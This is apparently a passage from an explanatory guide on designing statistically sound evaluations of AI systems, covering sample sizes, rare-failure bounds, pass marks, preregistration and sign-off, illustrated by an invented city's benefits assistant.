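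Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. Intervals that counted every run as a separate case were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set of 99. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

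Their explanation starts from the two sources of uncertainty in a score:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance between runs ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of cases

More runs reduce only the second term. In this study that term was small, because on average the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Repetition would help more at a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random the outputs are), since the models in this study ran at a fairly low one.

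Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs of each problem in a pilot, mainly to measure each source of variation, and then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Their cost formula makes five runs worthwhile when a new problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. An enquiry that experts have to label may well cost that much, so five runs are reasonable for the city. The city also needs five runs for people in crisis, where it judges the system by its worst run. To calculate the interval, the city should average the five runs of each enquiry and count the result as one case.

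Different cases can also be related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school maths problems built from templates, each with many variants that have different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small maths model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, so with only ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

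A standard correction from survey research, the design effect, estimates how much the relatedness costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases from each source and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar results from the same source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of unrelated cases that would be equally informative. For the maths problems *ρ* was about 0.74, so ten variants per template give a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems are as informative as about 13 unrelated ones. Relatedness matters much less in some tests. In a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, *ρ* was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from only two projects were as informative as about 26 random ones.

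Suppose the invented city had only 50 real enquiries in other languages and reached 200 cases by writing each enquiry in four wordings. With *ρ* at 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, so the 200 cases would give only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 5.5 points to 8.8. The city can estimate *ρ* from its development set before it fixes the plan. Qiu found that estimates from separate pilot data restored roughly correct intervals for average accuracy. Estimates from the test itself did worse when the test had few sources, since it is hard to tell from ten templates how much templates differ.

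More cases of the same kind can't remove every uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that rankings of complete systems were reliable, at 0.94 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of the underlying models were much less reliable, because they depended on the software around the model. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1. This is another reason for the city to decide first what it wants to claim. It is evaluating one complete assistant, so it avoids most of this problem until somebody changes the software.

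### Rare failures

A clean result doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails at a certain rate, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − rate)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a rate of about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to harmful advice for the 1,000 people in crisis who would write to the invented assistant each month.

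| Clean cases | Upper limit on the failure rate | Harmful answers this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20 a month |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a month |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 a month |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | About 1 a year |

So if the city wants to show that harmful crisis advice is rarer than 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 cases with no failures. To find that many cases in its phone records, it would have to read about 150,000 randomly chosen calls. A safe assistant might also fail the test by chance. If its true rate were 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of passing.

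The city could instead test its safeguards separately. If the filter misses at most 5% of people in crisis, and the model gives harmful advice to at most 2% of those the filter misses, then at most 0.1% of people in crisis receive harmful advice. Testing the 5% and 2% limits takes far fewer cases than testing the 0.1% limit directly. But the city has to test the 2% limit on messages the filter actually missed, because those are probably the most ambiguous and the model may also do worse on them.

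Published sample sizes for rare failures are worth checking. A footnote in the Starter Kit puts the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000 for each category of risk. The figure comes from a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report on the assurance pilot, in which a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI states it without a calculation. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, and for this to reach 99.99%,

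*n* = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100

If a system fails once in 10,000 prompts on average, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of showing a failure. The mistake in the footnote may come from using that average as the required number of prompts. Correcting it strengthens IMDA's conclusion that testing for such failures by volume may be impractical. But a team that saw no failures in 10,000 prompts and relied on the footnote would be far too confident, because a system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of showing none.

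### What a clean result can prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this arithmetic to defend safety tests in general against critics who consider them almost worthless, and argues that the tests' value depends on how common the failure is.

The paper compares two hypotheses, that a system fails at a given rate or at half that rate, and calculates how strongly a test with no failures favours the lower one. It uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no failures is nearly 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. No test of practical size can provide strong evidence about very rare failures, so Kaur recommends that developers rely on other evidence for these instead of building ever larger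 benchmarks.

The calculation depends on three assumptions.

- The trials are approximately independent. A tester who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial and not a hundred.
- The scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter grader counts more answers as failures, so it measures a different and higher rate.
- The test cases resemble real use. Without this, a clean result sets no limit at all on the failure rate after release.

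The third assumption is often doubtful. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark of harmful requests with about 9,000 real questions to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This difference may be appropriate for a test of deliberate attacks, since real attacks also differ from ordinary use, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check against.

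If attackers who adapt their methods find no fault, that also means little unless they would have succeeded against an unsafe system. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The invented city could let its red team attack a copy of the assistant with the crisis filter switched off. If the team found nothing wrong with that copy either, its failure to find faults in the real assistant would not be evidence that the assistant is safe.

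The mathematics is old, as Kaur acknowledges, and the failure rates in the paper are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. But the sample sizes for a given rate don't depend on those estimates. Teams can also easily follow the paper's advice to publish the number of independent trials, the number of failures and the upper limit, instead of writing that they "observed no harmful outputs".

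### Kinds of pass mark

Once the city knows the number of cases and the margins, it can set its pass marks. IMDA describes several ways to do this, and most plans will need more than one.

A hard gate suits severe or irreversible failures, such as encouraging self-harm or producing illegal content, because a good average score can't compensate for them. IMDA sets the pass mark for these at zero failures in the test, while acknowledging that the product may still fail in rare cases. A gate also needs a minimum number of cases, because smaller tests are easier to pass. If an assistant gives harmful advice to 1 person in 1,000, a test with 150 cases has a 14% chance of catching it, while one with 2,995 has a 95% chance.

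If the law sets a minimum, the organisation must meet it. IMDA illustrates this with a rule that requires fraud detection systems to be 95% accurate. A legal minimum also avoids arguments inside the organisation, but the law may define accuracy differently from the plan, and a product that meets the minimum may still not be good enough for its users. Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, let the organisation choose the number.

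Comparing a system with people makes sense when it replaces their work, since the alternative to releasing it is to keep the present service. The comparison prevents the city from demanding perfection from the assistant while accepting 6,000 wrong answers a month from its staff. But human performance has to be measured too, and a real audit of 400 answers would give the staff's 88% a margin of 3.2 points. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Since the assistant's margin is 1.9 points, the margin for the difference would be 3.7 points, and a lead of 2.8 points would no longer be convincing.

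The city could reduce this problem by having experts grade the staff's recorded answers to the same test enquiries. It would then compare the two answers to each enquiry, so an unusually hard sample would affect both sets of answers. If the assistant and the staff tend to do badly on the same enquiries, this narrows the margin without adding cases.

Comparing a product with an earlier version takes little work and catches changes that make it worse. But the earlier version is a poor standard if it was bad, and small improvements in rare failures are hard to detect. Kaur calculates that an evaluation needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 1% to 0.5%. The invented city has no earlier version. It could look at similar products elsewhere, but their scores are comparable only if they are based on the same kinds of enquiries and the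 same grading rules, and IMDA notes that public rankings still mostly cover models rather than products.

For a new kind of product with nothing to compare it to, IMDA suggests a quick test on a small sample to see what scores are realistic. This can prevent an unrealistic pass mark, but it risks defining "good enough" as whatever the product already achieves. Before testing, the team should therefore write down how much harm from wrong answers it would accept.

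GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, developed Litmus, a testing service for government agencies that combines an overall pass mark with hard gates. IMDA reports that Litmus has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. The default pass mark is 95% safe answers, and agencies can change it. The reasoning is that most users are harmless and won't try sophisticated attacks, and no product can resist every creative attacker.

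A 95% pass mark on 1,600 prompts allows 80 unsafe answers, and all 80 could be dangerous advice. Litmus therefore treats the most serious failures separately. Even one answer that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens requires investigation and mitigation, whatever the overall score. Because the prompts are deliberately provocative, a 5% failure rate doesn't mean that one in twenty ordinary users would get an unsafe answer.

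### The decision rule for the invented city

The invented city adopts a rule with three conditions for full release.

1. Experts confirm no harmful answer to a person in crisis.
2. The lower limit of the 95% interval for overall accuracy exceeds 88%.
3. Every user group reaches 75%.

The second condition puts the burden of proof on the assistant, so an assistant exactly as accurate as the staff would pass only about 2.5% of the time. The third condition is necessary because getting every enquiry from people in crisis wrong would lower the assistant's overall score only from 90.8% to 89.4%. The 75% figure is a judgement, and the staff's accuracy in each group would be a better basis if the auditors had measured it.

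The table applies the second and third conditions to the results of the oversampled test.

| Result | Score | Lower limit | Pass mark | Judged by score | Judged by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 90.8% | 88.9% | 88% | Not used | Pass |
| Routine | 94% | 91.7% | 75% | Pass | Pass |
| Disputed claims | 86% | 81.7% | 75% | Pass | Pass |
| Not in English | 80% | 74.5% | 75% | Pass | Fail |
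| People in crisis | 70% | 62.7% | 75% | Fail | Fail |

The overall result passes, with a lower limit of 88.9%. The result for enquiries from people in crisis fails, with 70% accuracy, whichever figure the city uses. The interval extends to 77.3%, so the true accuracy for this group could be above 75%. But the city can't release an assistant to people in crisis just because it might be accurate enough.

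For enquiries in other languages, the system passes if "reaches 75%" refers to the score, which is 80%, but fails if it refers to the lower limit, which is 74.5%, and the rule does not specify which. Some statisticians would use a one-sided 95% limit here, with a factor of 1.645 instead of 1.96, which would raise the lower limit to 75.3%, a pass. One more correct answer out of 200 would also have brought the original lower limit just above 75%. The plan must therefore name the figure, the confidence level and the formula before anyone sees the results, because these choices can decide whether the system passes.

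Judging groups by their scores is simple, but a group whose true accuracy is just below 75% would pass almost half the time. Judging them by their lower confidence limits gives better protection, but fails more good systems when samples are small. With 200 cases, an assistant that is truly right 80% of the time has only about an even chance of passing. It would need about 500 cases to have a roughly four in five chance. Because a wrong answer about benefits can harm a resident, the city should probably use lower confidence limits and pay for the larger sample. If it can't afford one, it should say in the plan that it is judging the groups by their scores and accepts the greater risk.

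Under either reading, the assistant does not qualify for full release. The rule must also specify what happens next, which depends on which test the assistant failed. The city can limit the assistant to English with a simple check on the language of each message. Excluding people in crisis is harder, because they don't always say that they are in crisis. A limited release that sends them all to staff would depend entirely on the filter that identifies them, so the plan should allow it only if the filter has passed its own test.

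## Why the plan must be fixed before the results are known

The invented city's rule prevents a full release of its assistant, because the assistant was right on only 70% of enquiries from people in crisis and the rule requires 75%. Suppose the city had run the same tests without writing down a rule. The team would then have to decide what its mostly good results meant. It could truthfully report that the assistant is right 90.8% of the time, compared with 88% for the phone staff, without mentioning that about 300 people in crisis would get a wrong answer every month.

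### What a team can do once it has the results

Reporting only the overall figure is one of at least seven ways to turn this failure into a pass.

| Choice | What the city would do | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the metric that passed | Report only overall accuracy | 90.8%, above the staff's 88% |
| Drop awkward cases | Remove 10 of the 45 crisis enquiries the assistant got wrong, because their wording is unclear | 105 of 140 right, or 75% |
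| Rerun failures | Send the 45 failed enquiries again, and count the nine that now come out right | 114 of 150 right, or 76% |
| Lower the pass mark | Decide that 70% is realistic for such difficult enquiries | 70%, a pass |
| Merge user groups | Combine people in crisis with people who write in other languages | 78%, weighted by their shares of enquiries |
| Pick the best version | Test twenty sets of instructions and report the highest score | A score that the same version would probably not reach again |
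| Narrow the claim | Say that the assistant "answers routine benefit questions accurately" | 94% |

There is a reasonable argument for each of these, so the team could choose any of them without being dishonest. Some enquiries are too garbled to answer, and some failures come from a dropped connection. The auditors never measured how well the phone staff handle people in crisis, so the staff may do no better than 70%. Even the narrow claim is fine if the city also limits the release to routine questions.

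A team that has seen the results looks for excuses for the failures and doesn't question the passes. Suppose experts had removed the unclear enquiries without knowing how the assistant had answered them, and right and wrong answers were equally likely to come from unclear enquiries. The experts would have removed about 23 right answers along with the 10 wrong ones, and the score would have stayed at 70%.

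AI evaluations are especially exposed to this problem because repeating them takes little time and money. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who study people must recruit and pay more participants for every new attempt, while another run of a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Ordinary benchmarks are just as cheap to rerun, but their questions and metrics are fixed, so researchers have fewer choices to make.

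Vaccaro ran 2,430 variations of one experiment to see how much design choices matter. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency of a person's or model's estimate to drift towards a number presented just before. The variations differed in model family, instructions, question content and treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

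### How much luck can add

Suppose the team writes twenty versions of the assistant's instructions and tests each on 200 cases. All twenty are equally good, and each would be right on 80% of enquiries in the long run. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

Some versions will score above 80% by luck and others below it. With twenty independent scores, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

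expected best score = 80 + 1.87 × 2.83 = 85.3%

If the team then tested the winner on new cases, it would on average score 80%, like all the others.

The scores are independent if every version gets its own 200 cases. If all the versions answer the same cases, an easy set raises every score together, which doesn't help any version stand out. When half the variance is shared in this way, the expected gain is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to 3.7 points.

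| Versions tested | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| 20 | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 86.4% | 84.5% |

It is reasonable to choose the version that scores highest, since it is the most likely to be the best if the versions really differ. But the score used to choose it is, on average, higher than its true performance, so the team needs a second test to find out how good it is. A team that chooses on the development set can run that test on the locked set.

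Having many measures creates a similar problem. Suppose a system is not good enough on any of ten independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. The chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%

If a team tests ten measures, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, and chooses its main measure after seeing the results, it has a 40% chance of having at least one false pass to report. The chance is lower if the measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness would. The plan can reduce this risk by naming one main measure in advance or by making each test stricter. If each of the ten tests has a 0.5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is about 5%.

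If a rule requires a system to pass every measure, a good system can instead fail by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent measures has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. The invented city's rule also requires several passes, so even a good assistant may miss one, and somebody will then want to explain that result away. This is a good reason to keep the list short.

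### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers had much of this freedom until public registers took some of it away. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large trials from before and after that change. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all the trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

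Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the rate in the earlier trials.

Many other things changed around 2000, so Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They consider some other explanations unlikely. The share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not being tested against stronger alternatives. Almost all the later trials had industry support, but that would normally make positive results more likely. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI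 had also become more involved in running the trials.

The early trials may have succeeded more often partly because of what they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes on the list measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or the state of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. This doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because among trials that measured deaths or illness, by a rough count, 7 of 14 early ones succeeded and 1 of 21 later ones. The timing also raises doubt about the effect of registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many of them probably registered partway through.

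The study is therefore good evidence that something made success rarer, but weaker evidence that registration was the cause. There is similar evidence from psychology. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project that repeated published experiments. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Preregistered psychology studies also tend to find smaller effects than other psychology studies.

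### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI of reporting only the best result comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could privately test several unreleased versions there and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

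Singh and colleagues tested how much luck contributes by entering the same model twice without telling the operator. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, with four other models ranked in between. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical models' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that keeps the higher of two scores still biases its result upward.

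LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from choosing the best version, and their paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model.

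Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But they agree that the best of several scores is inflated, at least for a while. Although the operator's April 2026 policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions in private, it now marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. That is a sensible remedy, because those votes played no part in choosing which version to release.

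The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it submitted was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. A plan that names the exact version under test would prevent this kind of confusion.

Private tests can also reveal the questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this benchmark consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a model, so the result is weak evidence about a live leaderboard with human voters. The invented city's locked test set is also a fixed list graded mostly by a model, so it is closer to the benchmark than to the leaderboard. The result therefore suggests that a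 team that sees the test questions could raise its score a great deal without improving the assistant much.

### Tests on models that did not exist yet

A result is most convincing when nobody could have tuned the system to the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to guarantee this in research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. The researcher registers the whole analysis, including the instructions to the model, and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

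They tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written any of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. Large language models were not yet widely available to the public, so the researchers assumed that humans had written all the reviews and that the correct answer was none. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each covering two consecutive days, and said on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs.

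The researchers tested 20 models with 11 combinations of instructions and settings. They counted a false finding if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or, for the diaries, picked the second day at least 53% of the time. When they tried the same combination with the next model, 17 of the 23 false findings about the reviews disappeared, as did 32 of the 44 about the diaries.

The team then followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding with the last model before registration, only one still did with Grok 4.20. When the researchers built a real difference into the diary data, a test on the next model confirmed it about as often as a second test on the same model did, so the method did not appear to hide true effects.

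The diary result is less impressive than it looks because most of the false findings were probably luck. With 100 pairs, a coin toss would reach 53% almost a third of the time. About a quarter of all the diary results reached 53%, so a configuration that had produced one false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce another with the next model. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold. A conventional significance test would have required 59%, which only two of the diary results reached. The study is therefore better evidence that lucky results disappear on a retest than that the method would stop someone determined to cheat.

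The invented city needs to know about the version it is going to release, so it should test that version on enquiries that nobody on the team has read. Testing a model that doesn't exist yet isn't an option. The study also suggests that instructions that work well with one model may not work with its successor, which will matter if the city later changes models.

### What to write down beforehand

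Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents is a good checklist for the technical part of a plan. It asks for:

- the exact model version, not just its name, and the date of access if it runs on a supplier's computers
- every setting that affects the output, including limits on length, time and retries
- the full instructions, word for word
- the document collection and the search method, if the system looks things up
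- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- the grader's version and instructions, and what happens when graders disagree
- the treatment of refused, cut-off or unreadable answers
- the history of the pilot tests, including how many instructions and models the team tried.

The last item is easy to overlook. A team that tried fifteen sets of instructions before settling on one has done nothing wrong, but readers need to know about it because the chosen set may have scored best by chance.

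The template also separates confirmatory analyses, which test a claim from the plan, from exploratory ones, which look for new ideas in the data. The invented city might notice afterwards that the assistant does badly on housing benefit. This finding is worth reporting and investigating, but it is exploratory, and a team that searches enough topics will find one that looks bad.

Rules for reruns need particular care, and nobody should rerun an answer just because it is wrong. In their template, Thomas and colleagues suggest defining in advance what counts as an invalid output and rerunning each one once with identical settings. If it fails again, the researcher drops it or fills the gap by a method specified in the plan. The city should be stricter and count the second failure as a wrong answer, because a resident who gets an error message twice has not received correct advice.

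Others must be able to check when the plan was fixed. Public registers such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework timestamp each plan. If some details would help attackers, the city can give the plan to its auditors and publish only a checksum, as it does for the locked test set.

An evaluation plan is hard to reconstruct later from published results. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. The paper's reporting format leaves commitments made before the test to separate registers, because evaluators seldom publish them with the results. So if a team doesn't record its plan at the time, outsiders will probably never know what it was.

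The EU will make part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Paragraph 8 of *Article 9* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to test these systems before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The article doesn't explain "probabilistic", but a pass mark like the city's seems to fit, because the lower limit of a 95% interval has to exceed it.

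Article 9 does not specify how far in advance the provider must set the thresholds, who checks the date, or what happens if the provider changes them. A provider could run trials for months and write down its thresholds the day before the final test, which might satisfy the wording but would defeat much of the purpose. The city should therefore fix its pass marks before anybody has seen results from the final version, whether or not the Act applies to it.

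*AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes how a small company tested a product that writes social media posts, using 96 invented tasks. Before the formal test, the company fixed the tasks, the scoring rules and the stopping point. It limited the number of changes it could make to the system and kept every failed attempt. It also ruled out reusing the tasks as independent evidence once it had seen them.

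Giving the system a profile of the customer's brand raised the score for brand consistency by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but the increase was not statistically significant, and human reviewers' judgments about what had helped did not consistently match the model grader's. Zhao and colleagues still describe the improvements as "encouraging". Because the plan was prespecified, readers can see the numbers and disagree, though prespecification doesn't stop people from describing their results favorably.

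### People discover their criteria by reading answers

A serious objection to fixing the plan in advance is that people often don't know what they want from a system until they have seen what it produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found this among people grading a language model's outputs and called it "criteria drift". The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some before they could state their criteria. Some also gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

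*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, criticises earlier tools for requiring users to state their criteria at the start. The paper adds that discovering criteria from examples isn't sufficient for scoring either, because the final rules have to cover every case, including unusual ones.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria by comparing pairs of outputs. The new criteria went beyond those that people had written at the start, and included whether evidence supported the answer, whether the advice was practical, and whether the answer contained needless detail. A language model did most of the comparison, so the result is only suggestive, but people who have marked many essays will recognise the experience of finding new criteria as they read.

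The objection is right about how people work, and it would rule out a plan that the team finished before seeing any answers. But the team only has to finish the plan before anyone sees the system's answers on the locked test set. Until then, it can read as many development answers as it likes and change the plan every day.

Suppose the invented city's experts start with the rule that an answer must include every deadline. After grading thirty answers, they notice that the assistant often writes "you have one month to appeal" without saying when the month begins. Such an answer passes, but a resident could still miss the deadline. So the experts change the rule to require either a date or a clear starting point for the period, and regrade all thirty answers.

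The team also needs to know when to stop revising the criteria. It can grade a new batch of about 50 development answers, for example, with the current criteria. If the experts still want changes, they make them and grade another batch. When a batch leads to no changes and two experts grade it much the same way, the criteria are probably ready. Groups that may produce unusual answers, such as people in crisis, need their own batches.

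Even then, testing on the locked set may reveal a kind of failure that nobody foresaw. For example, the assistant might send people in crisis to an office that has closed, and the criteria might not cover addresses. The city should still report this failure, even though the plan doesn't cover it. It should report the planned result first, then regrade all the answers with a new criterion for addresses and report that result separately.

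How the city uses the second result should depend on its direction. If the new criterion reveals a danger, the city can stop the release at once. If it would turn a failure into a pass, the city should confirm the result on fresh cases before relying on it. This rule deliberately makes it easier to stop a release than to approve one, so an opponent of the assistant could keep inventing criteria to block it. But a needless delay leaves residents with the phone service they already have, while a mistaken release could lead the assistant to give someone in crisis harmful advice.

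### Revising a pass mark after the test

IMDA is more permissive about pass marks. Its Starter Kit tells organisations to set them before testing, to prevent "moving goalposts", but allows them to refine the marks afterwards. They may raise a pass mark if the harms are worse than expected, or lower it with proper justification, such as a new safeguard that makes errors less harmful. IMDA says the aim is to make the pass mark realistic and evidence-based, not to help the product pass.

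Raising a pass mark is easy to accept for the same reason as adding a criterion that reveals a danger. Lowering one is harder to defend, as IMDA's own example shows. Suppose the city responds to the 70% by having staff check every answer to a person in crisis before it goes out. An error in a draft is now less dangerous, so a lower pass mark for drafts may be reasonable. But the city has also changed the system, and nobody has tested the checked answers that residents will now receive. The pass mark for those answers can stay at 75%, and the city should test whether the assistant and the staff together reach it.

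The word "realistic" is more dangerous, because a team under pressure will be tempted to treat any failed test as evidence that the pass mark was unrealistic. If the city thinks 75% may be unachievable on crisis calls, it can check before the test by having experts grade the staff's recorded answers to such calls in the development set.

IMDA's allowance is reasonable for the next version of the plan. For the current release, the city should report the result against the original pass mark and treat any lower pass mark as a deviation.

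### Deviations, attempts and fresh cases

Some deviations are unavoidable. The supplier's service may break down in the middle of the test, or an expert may fall ill. A planned test may turn out so easy that every version gets full marks, and so can't help the city choose between them. The team then has to use its judgement, and should record in the log that it did. The invented city's log might look like this.

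| Date | Plan | What happened | Had anyone seen the results? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | The keeper runs all the cases in one day | The supplier's service failed for an hour, and the keeper repeated the 60 enquiries that had received no answer | No | None |
| 6 May | Two named experts grade the crisis answers | One fell ill, and a colleague with the same training took over | No | The two experts graded 20 answers in common as a check |
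| 11 May | The criteria do not mention office addresses | Experts found answers that named a closed office | Yes | Separate result, and a repair before release |

The fourth column matters most because a change made before anyone saw the results is usually harmless, while a later one may have been influenced by them, even if the reason is good. For later changes, the city should report the result with and without the deviation. If both lead to the same decision, there is little to argue about. The plan's sign-off rules must also name someone who may approve a deviation.

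The number of attempts needs a limit too. An assistant that is exactly as accurate as the phone staff has about a 2.5% chance of passing the city's test for overall accuracy. If the team could try ten times, with new cases each time, the chance that it would pass at least once would be

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22, or 22%

With two attempts it is about 5%. The invented city could allow one attempt and one retest, and require a new plan after a second failure. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that leaderboards publish every result permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. The city should also publish the first result next to the second, because a reader who sees only the pass can't tell that it was the second try.

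To fix the assistant, the team will want to read the 45 crisis enquiries it got wrong. Those enquiries then belong in the development set, so the retest needs fresh cases. The city locked a second set at the start for this reason.

The retest should cover all four user groups, because a fix for one group can harm another. For instance, telling the system to treat every sign of distress as an emergency might help people in crisis but send hundreds of residents with ordinary disputes to the staff queue.

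The keeper can make a locked set last longer by telling the team only whether each group passed. This reveals very little about the cases, but it also gives the team little help fixing failures. For most groups, the team can look for similar failures in the development set. For people in crisis, examples are scarce and the harm is greatest, so it is probably worth showing the team the failed cases and paying experts to prepare replacements.

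## Deciding who signs off the results

The invented city now has a fixed plan, a set of results and a log of deviations. The results rule out a full release of the assistant but allow a limited one, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead with it. If the plan doesn't assign that decision to anyone, the assistant will probably go live on the planned date because nobody is responsible for stopping it.

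### Four jobs

An evaluation involves four jobs, which the invented city divides as follows.

| Job | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the tests | Choosing the measures, cases, criteria and pass marks | An evaluation lead with benefits experts, after asking the developers for advice |
| Running the tests | Guarding the locked test set, running the assistant on it and collecting the grades | The keeper of the locked test set |
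| Challenging the tests | Looking for reasons why a good result might be wrong | The city's auditors, with a welfare adviser from a charity |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Deciding whether the failures that remain are tolerable | The director of benefits |

The director should do the last job because the director is also responsible for the phone service and can move staff to cover enquiries that the assistant hands over. An evaluation expert could explain the risk better but couldn't do anything about it. A committee can advise the director but shouldn't sign, because each member could assume that another had read the results.

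The people who built the assistant shouldn't be its only judges, because they want it to succeed and may build their own misunderstandings into the test. Suppose a developer believes that the month for an appeal starts when the decision letter arrives, while the law counts from the date on the letter. The developer writes the mistake into the assistant's instructions and later into the answer key. The assistant then gets full marks for telling residents the wrong deadline. A welfare adviser would probably notice the mistake within an hour, though even an honest developer would miss it.

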